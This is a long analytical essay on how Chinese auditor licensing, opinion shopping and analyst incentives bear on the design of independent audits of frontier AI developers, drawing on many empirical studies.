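Later research on how companies chose auditors supports part of the demand argument. Wang, Wong and Xia (2008), in *State ownership, the institutional environment, and auditor choice*, found that companies controlled by provincial, city or county governments were more likely than private ones to hire a small auditor from their own region. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Annual Report 2005–06*, 62% of 479 listed companies controlled by local governments used a small local auditor in 2003,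 meaning one in the same province and outside the national top ten, compared with 45% of 211 companies outside government control.

The university's explanation is that companies controlled by local governments could more easily get state bank loans and stock market listings, so they had less need to impress anyone with a good auditor. In regions where the government interfered less, or where credit markets or the law worked better, the two groups made similar choices, as one would expect if weak demand were the cause. Still, 45% is a lot, and suggests that many private companies either didn't value a big-name auditor or had ordinary reasons to hire locally.

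Wang and colleagues also consider local knowledge and collusion. The difference between indifference and collusion matters because an indifferent company will accept a strict auditor at the right price, whereas a colluding company will pay to avoid one. *The impact of government ownership and institutions on the reporting behavior* (Chan, Lin and Wong, 2010) found signs of favouritism. In regions with weak institutions, local auditors were more likely than auditors from elsewhere to give clean opinions to companies controlled by the local government. CUHK adds that local governments often pressed small local audit firms for clean opinions that would help a company issue shares, which was good for the officials' careers.

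"Nobody wanted strict audits" is probably too mild a description of some of these cases, because local officials actively wanted lenient ones. But most of the evidence is from the 2000s, so it can't establish why the large firms lost market share several years earlier.

### Cutting the firms loose

To make auditors more independent, China began ending state ownership of audit firms in 1997. *Auditor-government associations and auditor independence in China* (2001) reports that the number and percentage of non-standard opinions (roughly, modified ones) then rose dramatically. After considering other explanations, the paper attributes the increase to this separation. A firm without a government sponsor has to survive on the market, so it has more reason to fear the consequences of a bad audit.

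This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed in the same years. In 1998, for instance, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the stock market regulator, revoked the licences of two audit firms over failed audits. That could have made auditors across the country more careful, regardless of who owned their firms.

Gul, Sami and Zhou (2009), in *Auditor Disaffiliation Program in China and Auditor Independence*, compared, over the same years, audit firms that were separated from their state sponsors with firms that had never had one. Clients of the separated firms became more likely to receive a qualified opinion (one in which the auditor objects to something) and reported less income from outside their main business, which managers can use to make profits look better. The same two changes appeared among clients of the firms that had never had a sponsor. Gul and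 colleagues suggest that the closer regulatory surveillance that accompanied the separation may explain the changes.

If, to use invented numbers again, qualified opinions rise from 5% to 15% at the separated firms, a before-and-after comparison would put the effect of separation at ten percentage points. If they also rise from 5% to 12% at the other firms, seven of those points would probably have come anyway, which leaves an estimated effect of three points.

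Even this subtraction could mislead, because the separation may have caused part of the rise in the comparison group. When the separated firms become stricter, a client who is unhappy with some other auditor has fewer lenient firms to switch to, so that auditor can be stricter too with less risk of losing the client. I would guess that this effect is smaller than that of the surveillance, but these results don't measure it.

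Chan and Wu (2009), in *Aggregate Quasi Rents and Auditor Independence*, used a wave of audit firm mergers as a cleaner test. At the end of 1999, China had 106 firms licensed to audit listed companies, and on average each had fewer than ten such clients. New size requirements pushed many of them to merge. Some licensed firms merged with each other, while others absorbed unlicensed firms, which therefore had no listed clients.

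Both kinds of merger made the firm bigger, but only the first kind gave it more listed clients to lose. Chan and Wu's model refines the inequality from the first section, which assumed that an auditor who reports a problem always loses the client. In their version, leaving fines aside, the auditor keeps quiet if

f × V > p × a × R

Suppose an auditor has ten equal clients, each worth 1. Assume a 50% chance that a client leaves over a bad report (f), a 10% chance that the auditor's silence comes to light (p), and a loss of 50% of its other business if it does (a). By keeping quiet, the auditor avoids an expected loss of 0.5 from the client leaving and risks an expected loss of 10% × 50% × 9, or 0.45, from its other clients, so it keeps quiet. If it merges with a firm of the same size, it has 19 other clients and the expected loss from silence rises to 0.95, so it does better to report.

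Auditors issued modified opinions more often after mergers between two licensed firms, and the increase was larger when the merger added more listed clients. There was no significant change after the other mergers. Both kinds of merger happened in roughly the same years, so a general tightening by regulators can't easily explain the difference.

Chan and Wu also report that after the CSRC began investigating the audit firm Hubei LiHua in 2000, the firm's other clients quickly dropped it because they thought it professionally and politically unwise to stay. The regulator had made them worry about being seen with a suspect auditor, even if they didn't care about good audits.

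### Important clients and friendlier partners

An auditor has most to lose by offending a big client. Chen, Wu and Sun (2011), in *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China*, examined whether individual auditors were more lenient with the clients who mattered most to them. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to issue a modified opinion the more important the client was. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes that favoured investors, they were more likely to issue one to important clients.

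Auditors became stricter with important clients than with others, which is a little surprising, since they could have just treated all clients alike. Perhaps a scandal at a large company attracts more attention, so once regulators are serious, what an auditor can expect to lose by staying silent grows faster with the client's size than the fee does. An analysis of regulatory sanctions was consistent with this. But this is another comparison of two periods, and many things in China changed around 2001.

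*Client importance and audit quality*, by Chen, Li and Chi, provides contrary evidence. It measures audit quality by audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors get a company to make before it publishes its accounts. By this measure, more important clients received worse audits. Both findings could be true if auditors became strict where regulators could see the result and stayed lenient where they couldn't.

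Demand for strict audits was growing by then. According to *Audit Firm Size Effects*, some 200 to 250 listed companies passed from state to private control between 1996 and 2002. In 2001 the CSRC ordered companies to appoint independent directors, who would choose the auditor. From 2001 to 2003, larger audit firms issued more modified opinions and charged more. The ten largest increased their share of clients from 24% to 29%, and the paper suggests that the flight from quality had stopped or even reversed. The ten firms' share of fees fell over the same period, however, so some of their new clients may have come for a discount. When Zhang and Huang repeated the analysis for 2017 to 2019, the link between size and modified opinions was no longer statistically significant.

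A company that wants a friendlier audit opinion can ask its audit firm for a different partner, which attracts much less notice than changing firms. In China, partners sign audit reports by name, so *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) could look for this practice in 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012.

The method compares what happened with what would probably have happened otherwise. A statistical model estimates a company's chance of receiving a modified opinion if its audit partner changes and if the partner stays. Suppose the chance is 10% with a change and 25% without one. One such company proves nothing, but if partners tend to change in just those cases where a change helps the client, somebody is probably deciding whether to change them on that basis.

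They found that companies succeeded in shopping this way, especially when they were an important source of income for the audit firm. Shopping worked less often at audit firms organised as partnerships than at those organised as corporations. Companies that succeeded had less reliable earnings figures. When the opinion improved, the new partner had a record of issuing more clean opinions than the old one. *Partner-Level internal control opinion shopping and its economic consequences* reports the same practice in Chinese audits of internal controls.

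Some switches are harmless. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) examines American companies that avoided a warning that they might not survive by moving to another office of the same audit firm. These companies tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy, and their later earnings figures were more reliable than those of companies that tried to avoid the warning this way and failed. They may have left an office that gave too many false alarms.

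Regulation can make auditors stricter even when their clients don't want a stricter audit. Liu and Tong (2023), in *The Effect of Public Firm Audit Regulation on Private Firm Auditing*, studied a Chinese rule that required more rigour and transparency only in audits of public companies. Partners then issued more modified opinions to their private clients as well. This finding somewhat weakens DeFond and colleagues' conclusion. Strict rules changed what auditors wrote, but strict firms lost clients where those clients could go elsewhere and nobody else objected. China has since targeted clients directly. According to the trade publication *Rankings report*, its revised law also punishes companies that collude with their auditors.

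### Who would want a strict AI audit?

An AI developer that hires a demanding auditor faces delays, awkward questions and perhaps a bad report, so it will willingly hire one only if somebody it depends on insists. China's experience suggests looking for people who are harmed when a clean report is wrong and who have the power to respond.

Governments are large customers and could refuse to buy models that haven't been strictly audited. But a government that also wants its AI industry to win may behave like the Chinese local officials who wanted their companies to list. It would help if the agency that sets the audit conditions did not also promote the industry.

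Insurers have a clearer interest in strict audits, because they pay when things go wrong. Suppose a policy covers up to $50 million of damage, and a strict audit cuts the chance of a full claim from 4% to 2% a year. The insurer saves an average of $1 million a year and can pass on part of that as a discount, which gives policyholders a financial reason to choose a strict audit. But the insurer's incentive stops at the policy's limit, since it pays $50 million even if a model causes $5 billion of damage. And with few past claims to study, insurers will struggle at first to tell which auditors' reports are reliable.

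Investors want to know about anything that could lead to lawsuits or a product ban, but they have less reason to worry about harm the company will never have to pay for. They may also have no say in choosing the auditor, like small shareholders in China before 2001. The White House accord's independent board committee could choose the auditor instead, much as China's independent directors did.

Large customers, such as banks and hospitals, can switch to another developer. They will want evidence that a model handles their own work reliably and keeps their data safe. A bank's purchasing department will care much less about whether a stranger could use the same model to build a weapon. Demand for evidence is weakest when the risks fall on people who have no contract with the developer, and the state probably has to require evidence about those risks itself.

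The announced terms of the accord do not appear to stop a developer from changing evaluators without giving a reason. Listed companies in the United States have to announce a change of auditor and disclose recent disagreements, and the former auditor states in a letter whether the company's account is right. A similar rule for AI would cost little and would still let developers replace a slow or incompetent evaluator.

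A developer with several evaluators can avoid scrutiny without dismissing any of them. It can give the awkward question to the most agreeable one, or ask an evaluator to send someone else, as Chinese companies did with audit partners. Chen, Peng and colleagues could detect that practice because partners signed their names and there were thousands of audits to compare. Six large developers will never produce enough cases for statistical analysis, so the public would need to know who led each evaluation, what it covered, and why either changed.

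## Does licensing auditors raise quality or only limit entry?

Licensing is the obvious way to keep companies from hiring lenient auditors. China has tried it, dropped it and begun to bring some of it back. Until 2020, only 40 approved firms could audit listed companies. A new securities law then allowed any accounting firm that filed its details with the authorities to do this work, and by April 2023 the number of firms had reached 116. Two studies find that audits improved after the change, but the same law also raised the penalties for bad work, which may explain the improvement. From January 2027, the government will again control who may audit listed companies.

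### What a licence can do

Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors if the licensing exam tests competence well. Suppose 60 of 100 audit firms are competent, and an exam passes 90% of the competent firms and 20% of the others. Then 62 firms pass, and 54 of them, or 87%, are competent. Six competent firms are shut out, but clients are much less likely to hire an incompetent one. Now suppose the exam has nothing to do with competence and passes half of each group. Fifty firms pass and 60% of them are competent, the same share as before, so licensing has halved the number of auditors without raising quality.

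Even a good examination tests skill better than honesty. The environmental auditors in Gujarat had government certification, and many still reported false readings.

A licence also gives its holder something to lose, which is the term R in the earlier inequality. It is tempting to think that scarce licences make auditors honest by pushing up fees, but higher fees also make the client who wants a favour more valuable. For a firm that has N clients worth v each, and would lose all the others along with its licence, the condition for reporting a problem becomes

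p × (L + (N − 1) × v) > v

Doubling v doubles what the firm would lose with its other clients, but it also doubles the temptation and leaves the fine L unchanged, so higher fees alone don't help. A government can help by letting fewer firms share the market, because each firm then has more clients to lose.

China's market shows the size of this effect. In 1999, licensed firms had fewer than ten listed clients each on average. By the 2017 reporting year, 40 firms audited 3,503 listed companies, or about 88 each, according to the regulator's *Analysis of the 2017 Securities Audit Market* (CSRC, 2018). If we ignore fines, a firm with ten equal clients stays honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 11%, while for a firm with 88 the chance need only be just over 1%. If the same companies were spread over 116 firms, each firm would have about 30 clients, and the necessary chance would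 rise to about 3.4%.

Clients were concentrated in a few firms. The eight firms with the most clients audited 62.5% of the companies, or about 270 each, while the other 32 audited about 40 each. If a regulator closed one of the eight, hundreds of companies would have to find a new auditor in a market with few alternatives. Limiting the number of firms therefore gives each one more to lose, but it also makes the regulator less willing to close one.

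Clients also pay more when licensed auditors are scarce. According to the CSRC, licensed firms made up 0.5% of Chinese accounting firms and employed 27% of the certified accountants, but took 59% of the profession's revenue. Their revenue per certified accountant was about four times that of unlicensed firms. Some of that gap must come from bigger clients and harder work. Not all of it depended on the licence, because securities work brought in only 29% of the licensed firms' income.

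A separate licence for mainland firms that audit Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong has been even scarcer. In May 2026 the authorities approved two more firms, the first additions since 2010, and GMT Eight expects listing costs to fall as a result (*Two Mainland Accounting Firms Approved for H‑Share Audits*, 2026).

### What the old licence tested

The Ministry of Finance and CSRC set out the conditions for the old licence in a joint *Notice on Accounting Firms' Securities and Futures Business* (2007) and tightened them in 2012. A firm needed five years in business, at least 200 certified accountants aged 65 or under, 25 partners, and annual revenue of 80 million yuan (roughly $12 million), three-quarters of it from audits. Its liability insurance and reserves had to total at least 80 million yuan. It also needed working quality controls and no penalties in the previous three years.

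Most of these conditions measure size. A large firm can afford specialists and can pay damages, but nobody examined whether its audits found problems. The requirement for good quality controls comes closest to testing audit quality, and the authorities could inspect audit files to check it. A firm with two or more penalties in two years failed that requirement. It then had to stop taking on securities work and correct its failings within two months, or lose its licence.

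One licence condition may even have discouraged honest reporting. From its third year with the licence, a firm had to have at least five listed clients a year or earn at least 5 million yuan from auditing listed companies, so a firm near the minimum had an extra reason not to upset a client. But the authorities also promised to watch firms that charged unusual fees or took over a client from another auditor, which was a sensible way to look for opinion shopping.

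### From approval to filing

China has changed the entry rules three times since 2020, counting the change due in 2027:

| From | What a firm must do to audit listed companies | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2020 | Get approval, after meeting fixed size conditions | 40 |
| March 2020 | File its details after signing its first client | 54 in 2020, 116 by April 2023 |
| April 2025 | File, and pass checks on its management, staff and insurance | 114 in November 2024, shortly before the change |
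| January 2027 | Pass "admission control", on terms still to come | Unknown |

Filing was a light requirement. Under the rules reprinted in CICPA's *Guidance Handbook* for accounting firms in securities work (2024), a firm had to send in its details within ten working days of signing its first contract or face a fine of at most 200,000 yuan. The same article of the securities law still required firms that give investment advice to get official approval, so legislators had not rejected licensing in general.

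The old licence was evidently not the only thing keeping firms out, since only around 1% of China's approximately 11,000 accounting firms had filed by late 2024. Small firms don't have the staff and insurance needed to audit a listed company, and the heavier penalties may have put off others.

### Did audits get better?

*Relaxation of Access Regulations for Securities Audit and Audit Quality* (Zhang and Balia, 2024) covers 23,347 yearly observations of listed companies from 2016 to 2022. Zhang and Balia couldn't see the audits, so they judged them by the resulting accounts.

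A company that delivers goods in December and gets paid in March counts the profit in December. The gap between profit and cash is called accruals. Accruals rest on estimates, so managers who want to improve their profits on paper often do it there. The Jones model predicts what a company's accruals should normally be:

TA / A = k₁ × (1 / A) + k₂ × (ΔREV − ΔREC) / A + k₃ × (PPE / A) + ε

TA is total accruals, or operating income minus cash flow from operations. A is total assets a year earlier, ΔREV is the change in sales, ΔREC is the change in what customers owe, and PPE is the original cost of property, plant and equipment. The researchers estimated the three k's separately for each industry and year. The remainder, ε, is called discretionary accruals because ordinary business doesn't explain it and managers may have chosen it. A large ε, positive or negative, counts as a sign of a poor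 audit.

Discretionary accruals averaged 7% of assets. From 2020 onwards they were about 0.6 percentage points smaller, after adjusting for each company's size, debt, profitability and growth. Zhang and Balia also report a fall of 5.8 points after adjusting for every individual company and year. That is hard to believe, because it would have removed most of the discretionary accruals in the market. Adjusting for each year separately also leaves no difference between the periods before and after 2020 to measure, since those periods are only groups of years.

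Zhang and Balia's comparison with a control group is more useful. They treated clients of the Big Four, the four largest international accounting firms, as unaffected by the reform because those firms had steady clients and faced little threat from newcomers. The estimates imply that discretionary accruals stayed at about 6% of assets at Big Four clients and fell from about 8.1% to 6.8% at other auditors' clients.

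Audits outside the Big Four seem to have improved, but easier entry is only one possible explanation. IFLR's *PRIMER* on the securities law describes stricter disclosure duties, higher fines and a new system for listing shares, all in force from 1 March 2020. CICPA's explanatory note on its response to the law mentions both the end of the entry threshold and much higher penalties for violations. If the Big Four were already careful, higher fines, like easier entry, would have affected the other firms most. Using the Big Four as a control group therefore can't separate the effect of competition from that of stiffer penalties.

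The later period also falls almost entirely within the pandemic. Disrupted sales and late payments probably made accruals harder to predict, which would hide an improvement rather than create the appearance of one. But Big Four clients tend to be larger companies, and the pandemic may have affected them differently. Zhang and Balia report no check that the two groups were moving in parallel before 2020, so the gap might already have been closing.

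A bigger problem is that the study excluded companies that the stock exchanges had marked for "special treatment", mostly for repeated losses or other financial trouble. Excluding them is a common way to keep extreme values out of a calculation. But companies in trouble have the most reason to look for a lenient auditor, so if newcomers were selling leniency, these companies were the most likely buyers.

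The study also did not look at the newcomers' own audits. The non-Big Four group includes all the other firms that already had the old licence. Suppose discretionary accruals were 8% of assets at 100 companies. If 95 stay with established auditors and their accruals fall to 7%, while five move to newcomers and theirs rise to 15%, the average still falls to 7.4%. The reform would appear to have raised audit quality even though the newcomers' audits were poor.

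Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Does Audit Market Competition Improve Audit Quality?*, come closer to isolating the effect of competition. Over the same years, they compared audit firms that faced more competition after the reform with firms that faced less. The firms facing more competition cut their fees and lost clients more often, and their audits improved. The improvement was greatest where the auditor had less expertise, and in regions where the government interfered more or the rule of law was weaker. This is surprising, because earlier studies in China found local favouritism in regions with weak institutions, and Newton and colleagues found that American companies succeed in opinion shopping mostly where competition is strong. Perhaps competition improves audit quality when penalties are rising and otherwise harms it, but Xu and Zheng's results can't show whether this is true.

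The evidence on fees points to penalties. Balia's *Legal Liability, Institutional Environment and Audit Pricing* finds, in a sample of 26,057 yearly observations, that the law raised fees, and attributes the rise to auditors' heavier liability and closer scrutiny. If scarcity had kept fees high, they should have fallen once the number of firms nearly tripled. Guo, Li and Wang's *Legal Infrastructure and Audit Fees* (2024) also finds higher fees and cites the greater risk of punishment. It names the less concentrated market as a second cause, which is surprising because more competition would normally lower fees. These results don't contradict Xu and Zheng's, because fees could have risen across the market while the firms most exposed to competition raised theirs less.

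China let in 76 more firms while raising the penalties for bad audits, and average audit quality did not visibly collapse. This is good evidence against the claim that only a few large firms can do the work, but much weaker evidence that easier entry improved audits. A government that opened the market without raising penalties might get a different result.

### Why China is closing the door again

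The revised *Filing Measures* (Ministry of Finance and CSRC) tightened checks on newcomers in April 2025 (Shenzhen Stock Exchange, 2025). Officials now verify a firm's first filing by reading its documents and interviewing people, and they visit if necessary. The firm needs a working system of quality management, a good record, and staff and insurance that "match" its work. The revision did not restore a requirement for a fixed number of accountants or partners.

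The rules also state that a filing does not mean the authorities recognise the firm's competence, and they forbid firms to use their filing in exaggerated advertising. A filed firm that falls short gets six months to improve. If it does not improve enough, the authorities publish that fact and watch the firm closely, but this failure is not among the specific grounds for removing it from the list.

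On 26 June 2026, China's legislature revised the law on accountants. The finance minister's *Explanation of the Draft Amendment* (Gazette of the NPC Standing Committee, 2026) cites frequent audit fraud at listed companies, auditors who neglected their duty as gatekeepers, incomplete supervision and penalties that were too light. The minister did not blame the firms that had entered since 2020. Some of the frauds may have happened under the old licence or at firms that had held it, so the policy change doesn't prove that easier entry caused them.

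Article 32 of the revised law, reproduced in Xinhua's *Decision on Amending the Law on Certified Public Accountants* (2026), sets out the new admission rule in one sentence. It requires the Ministry of Finance to work with other departments "in accordance with relevant laws" to control which accounting firms may audit listed companies and other financial activities. It sets no minimum size and no examination. The securities law, as reproduced in CICPA's handbook, requires auditors only to file, so unless that law also changes, admission control may turn out to be a stricter form of filing.

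The details were still missing in July, when the ministry told local authorities to review their rules and called for faster work on the remaining rules, according to Lexis China's *MOF Calls for Effective Implementation of the Newly Revised Law* (2026).

Another article clearly bars securities work by firms with limited liability, which need only five certified accountants and 300,000 yuan in capital. That leaves partnerships, whose partners can be liable for the firm's debts.

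The draft law would also have banned firms from winning clients through "vicious low-price competition". The Gazette's report on the last round of changes recommends deleting the phrase and leaving such cases to competition and pricing law, and the adopted text doesn't contain it. The government will therefore control who enters the market, but it won't use the accountants' law to stop firms already in it from competing on price.

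### Can anyone write an AI auditor's licence yet?

The White House accord requires outside auditors, but there is no agreed qualification for them. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation. The basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended). An organisation could earn accreditation through its accredited staff and quality controls, and an oversight body could later revoke it.

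Anyone could still do an audit without accreditation, so it is not a licence. It would start to work like one if governments bought only from developers with accredited auditors, as the paper suggests for some purchases. Accreditation can begin before any legislature acts, but losing it would do an auditor little harm until buyers insist on it.

A licensing exam for AI auditors would be hard to mark because researchers don't agree on what an AI audit should assess. Brundage and colleagues worry about setting standards too early, since official standards take years to update while AI changes within months. Rigid standards would lead to box-ticking, while loose ones would let companies shop around for an auditor who will give a favorable opinion.

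They do suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which could show when an examination is possible. A licensing body could give five teams the same model, records and staff interviews, and compare their reports. If the teams disagree about whether the safeguards work, a pass mark would mostly reflect the examiner's opinions, and the licence would be nearly as useless as the examination in the earlier example. Agreement wouldn't prove competence, because all five teams could miss the same flaw, so the body should also hide known faults in the material and count how many each team finds.

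A licensing exam could already cover parts of an AI auditor's job. It could test whether candidates know how many test runs are needed to support a claim, how to keep a stolen laptop from exposing a developer's secrets, and how to check that a company ran the tests it promised. Examiners can mark these answers without deciding how safe a model should be.

International standards have started with a similar part of the job. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies, responsibilities and routines for handling AI. Auditors have certified management systems for quality and information security for decades, so there is a method to test them on. But a certificate shows only that a company manages AI in an orderly way, not that a particular model is safe.

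A state could also license auditors without an examination and regulate their conduct instead. An auditor would have to disclose its income, keep its working papers, protect secrets and submit to inspection. It would lose its licence for lying about a test or hiding a payment, but not for an honest misjudgement, because nobody could yet say what the right judgement was. Such a licence would screen out few incompetent auditors, but it would give every auditor a reason to avoid misconduct. A similar California bill of 2025, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. This scheme resembles China's filing system more than its old licence, and it would need a similar warning that enrolment does not prove competence.

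Who is shut out depends on the licensing conditions. Large accounting firms could easily meet size conditions like those in China's old licence, such as 25 partners and $12 million in insurance. METR, Apollo Research and the other small organisations that now evaluate frontier models would almost certainly fail them, although they have more of the rare expertise than the accounting firms do. Brundage and colleagues also want to recruit academics, including graduate students, who would not meet these conditions either. A rule barring anyone who has worked for developers would exclude many of the remaining experts.

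They would let people without accreditation do limited work, such as technical analysis, inside an audit team. A law could do the same by requiring a licence only to sign the audit's conclusion. The licensed organisation would be responsible for that conclusion and would hire whoever knew the subject. Small evaluators would keep their work, but they might lose the right to publish findings that the signing firm would rather leave out. The licence should protect that right.

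The number of licences matters more than it did in China, because there are only six large clients. If three specialist auditors share them equally and have no other business, each has two clients. By the earlier formula, an auditor with two clients stays honest only if exposure is certain, so the fear of losing the other client isn't enough. A single auditor with all six would have more to lose, but no regulator could revoke its licence without stopping every audit in the country. Entry limits can't solve this problem, so most of the pressure to stay honest would have to come from penalties, inspection or a different way of paying auditors.

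Any licence will also come after the first auditors have started work. China gave existing firms time to comply. When it tightened the old licence in January 2012, holders had until the end of 2013, and in 2025 firms that had already filed got a year. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, which leaves time to register the evaluators already at work, compare their conclusions, and write an examination based on what the better evaluators do.

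## Did exams, ethics codes and registration make analysts credible?

AI auditors will work for some time before anyone can license them, so they need other ways to earn trust. Stock analysts were long in the same position. Few countries made them pass an exam, so the profession created its own exams and code of ethics. The evidence suggests that exams are associated with better analysis and that ethics training reduces misconduct. But exams don't remove the incentive to please clients, and in Asia's emerging markets, analysts were most optimistic where their employers could win business from share issues.

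### What analysts told investors

A share price moves partly with the whole market and partly because of news about the company. Analysts visit factories and question managers, so one would expect them to supply the second kind of information. Chan and Hameed (2006), in *Stock price synchronicity and analyst coverage in emerging markets*, tested this with a simple model:

r = α + β × m + ε

Here r is the return on a share, m is the return on the market, and ε is the part of the share's return that the market doesn't explain. R² is the proportion of the variation in the share's return that the market explains. If R² is 0.2, the other 80% comes from the company itself or from noise. More analysts should mean more company news and so a lower R². But Chan and Hameed found that in emerging markets, shares with more analysts moved more closely with the market.

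Those analysts still gave investors some information. Prices of heavily covered shares tended to move before those of other shares, even after allowing for company size. Changes in the forecasts for heavily covered companies also moved the prices of companies that few analysts followed. This looks like information about the economy as a whole, which helps an investor decide how much to put into Brazil or Thailand but doesn't help identify a particular dishonest company.

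R² is a rough measure, however. The part of a share's price movement that the market doesn't explain partly reflects rumour and manipulation, so good analysts could raise R² by reducing their influence. Analysts may also prefer to cover companies that follow the economy anyway, such as large banks, though that wouldn't easily explain why the shares they cover move first.

Research summarised by CFA Institute (2013), the professional body that runs the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, found the same overall pattern in China, but "star" analysts were an exception. Their coverage made shares move less with the market, and their earnings forecasts were more accurate. Skilled analysts could evidently find company-specific information.

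Investors did listen to analysts. *The value of stock analysts' recommendations* (Moshirian, Ng and Wu, 2009) studied 13 emerging countries from 1996 to 2005 and found that prices reacted strongly to recommendations and to changes in them. It also found that analysts' recommendations had a stronger positive bias than in developed markets, and that analysts preferred fast-growing companies that were already expensive relative to their book value.

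*Home-Biased Analysts in Emerging Markets* (Lai and Teo, 2008) covers 139,504 recommendations from eight Asian markets, including India, between 1994 and 2003. About 23% of the ratings were negative, compared with 5% in the United States. The claim that analysts in emerging markets are too optimistic is therefore too broad. Who employs the analyst matters more than whether the market is emerging, and foreign brokers wrote most of the recommendations in this sample.

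Lai and Teo found that analysts at local brokers were more optimistic than analysts at foreign ones. Shares that local analysts upgraded did worse than shares that foreign analysts upgraded, by about 7.2% a year. But local downgrades were the better warning, since the shares did worse than those downgraded by foreign analysts, by about 14.2% a year. Neither a lack of skill nor better information explains both results, because less skill should have made all of the local analysts' advice less valuable to investors, and better information should have made all of it more valuable. An analyst who is reluctant to criticise a company probably has a strong reason for downgrading it.

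The likely cause is investment banking. Local banks managed at least 78% of share issues in each of the eight countries, so their analysts had more business to protect. The gap in optimism widened when share issues boomed or local banks won more of them, and differences in this business could explain the whole gap.

Investors who know about a bias can discount it, as Agrawal and Chen pointed out, but Lai and Teo's Korean trading data show that they didn't discount enough. After a "buy" from a local analyst, local institutions bought 1.48 times as much as they sold after a local "sell", although the "sell" contained more news. Foreign investors were instead too suspicious of foreign analysts' "buy" ratings.

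Evidence from Latin America also favours foreign brokers, though by a modest margin. *Who are the Best?* (Bacmann and Bolliger, 2003) concluded that foreign analysts there produced more timely and more accurate forecasts. Bolliger's thesis, *On The Properties of Financial Analyst Earnings Forecasts* (2003), gives the details, using 71,597 forecasts for 450 companies in seven countries from 1993 to 1999. In 1,741 comparisons, each for one company in one year, the foreign analysts were on average more accurate than the local ones 58% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. Both groups often made large errors, with a median of 28% of actual earnings for local analysts and 29% for foreign ones, before correcting for how early they made their forecasts.

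Bolliger also looked at who revised forecasts first and who followed. Analysts at foreign brokers made up 39% of the cases examined but 48% of the leaders. Share prices fell after foreign analysts cut their forecasts but did not react significantly after local analysts cut theirs. The difference between the two reactions was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that investors trusted foreign analysts more.

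Bae, Stulz and Tan's *Do Local Analysts Know More?* seems to contradict all this. Across 32 countries, it found that local analysts made more precise forecasts, especially where companies disclosed little. But it counted analysts as local if they lived in the country, whereas Bolliger's study and Lai and Teo's went by where the broker had its headquarters. An American bank's analyst who lives in São Paulo is local by the first definition and foreign by the second. Lai and Teo cite a study of Taiwan in which analysts working in the local offices of foreign employers gave the best recommendations. Analysts seem to do better when they live near the companies they cover, and worse when they work for a bank that wants those companies' business.

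### How ten analysts missed Sino-Forest

Sino-Forest was a timber company that operated in China and sold its shares in Toronto. Investment Executive reports that the company raised about US$3 billion from investors between 2003 and 2010 and was worth more than $6 billion by March 2011. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Really bad financial advice*, ten analysts covered the company at that point; nine rated the shares "buy" or "outperform", and one rated them "hold".

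In June 2011, a research firm called Muddy Waters published a report that called Sino-Forest a near-total fraud. Muddy Waters is a short seller, which means it borrows shares, sells them, and profits if it can buy them back for less. It accused Sino-Forest of feeding false data to Pöyry, a consultancy that valued the company's forests, and said Pöyry's reports did nothing to establish that Sino-Forest was legitimate. The shares had lost three-quarters of their value by the time the regulator raised its own concerns about fraud.

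The following January, Sino-Forest itself warned investors not to rely on its past accounts or the audit reports on them, and in March it asked a court for protection from its creditors (Ontario Securities Commission, 2012). After about 190 days of hearings, the Ontario Securities Commission's final ruling, *Sino-Forest Corporation (Re)* (2017), described the company's dealings in standing timber as an elaborate scheme to defraud investors. The company had secretly controlled trading partners that it presented as independent and produced deceptive paperwork for its purchases and sales.

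Ten analysts are more likely than one to detect a fraud if they investigate separately. Suppose each has a 30% chance of detecting it. The chance that all ten miss it is then 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they all rely on the same false documents, that chance stays at 70%. Sino-Forest's analysts worked from the same audited accounts and forest valuations, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Even the company's former finance chief admitted to relying too heavily on what managers overseas had said.

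Muddy Waters had a reason to exaggerate, and in June 2011 investors couldn't know whether it had. They waited six years for an official answer. But Muddy Waters also stood to earn a great deal by finding a fraud, while analysts at brokers earned nothing extra for looking for one.

### Dinners and votes in China

China's analysts had a strong incentive to impress fund managers, whether or not their research was good. Since 2003 the magazine *New Fortune* has run an annual ranking in which fund managers vote for the best analysts. Bloomberg's *Scandal-Plagued Analyst Contest Halted as China Cracks Down* put ordinary pay for an analyst with five years' experience at about $75,000 a year, while an analyst on the list could earn $1 million or more. If a season of expensive dinners raised an analyst's chance of making the list by ten percentage points, it would add over $90,000 to their expected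 pay, more than a year's ordinary salary.

In September 2018, as voting opened for *New Fortune*'s analyst ranking, a video of staff at the broker Founder Securities partying with a client spread online. The firm suspended two analysts, and Bloomberg's *Analysts suspended after racy video of client party goes viral* adds that they were barred from the contest. Within days, 30 brokers had withdrawn under pressure from the authorities, and *New Fortune* suspended that year's ranking. More than 1,500 analysts from 43 brokers were due to compete for the votes of about 1,600 institutional investors, who managed some $10 trillion.

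The Securities Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body, wanted to ban brokers from linking pay to rankings and analysts from asking for votes by email or social media (Bloomberg's *China Steps Up Clampdown on Analyst Rankings After Scandals*). It included both bans in the rules it issued in October 2019. *New Fortune* then restarted its analyst contest with more quantitative criteria and promised that auditors would review the selection (Yicai Global's *China biggest analyst contest tries to bury scandals with fresh start*).

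The rules seem to have changed how analysts spent their time. *Analyzing the Analysts*, a preliminary draft by Wang, Chang and Wongsunwai (2023), compared analysts who were likely to have been soliciting votes with those who weren't. The first group included analysts who had made the list without regularly coming first, on the theory that soliciting votes is unnecessary for regular winners and pointless for analysts with no chance. A second test used brokers that the Chinese press had named for soliciting votes.

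After the rules came in, the suspected brokers cut business entertainment spending by more than the others did. Their analysts visited companies more often and wrote better industry reports, mainly during the voting season. Their reports on individual companies did not improve, which resembles Chan and Hameed's finding. The draft's explanation is that investors in surveys rank industry knowledge as the most important thing an analyst can offer, so the analysts gave voters more of what they wanted.

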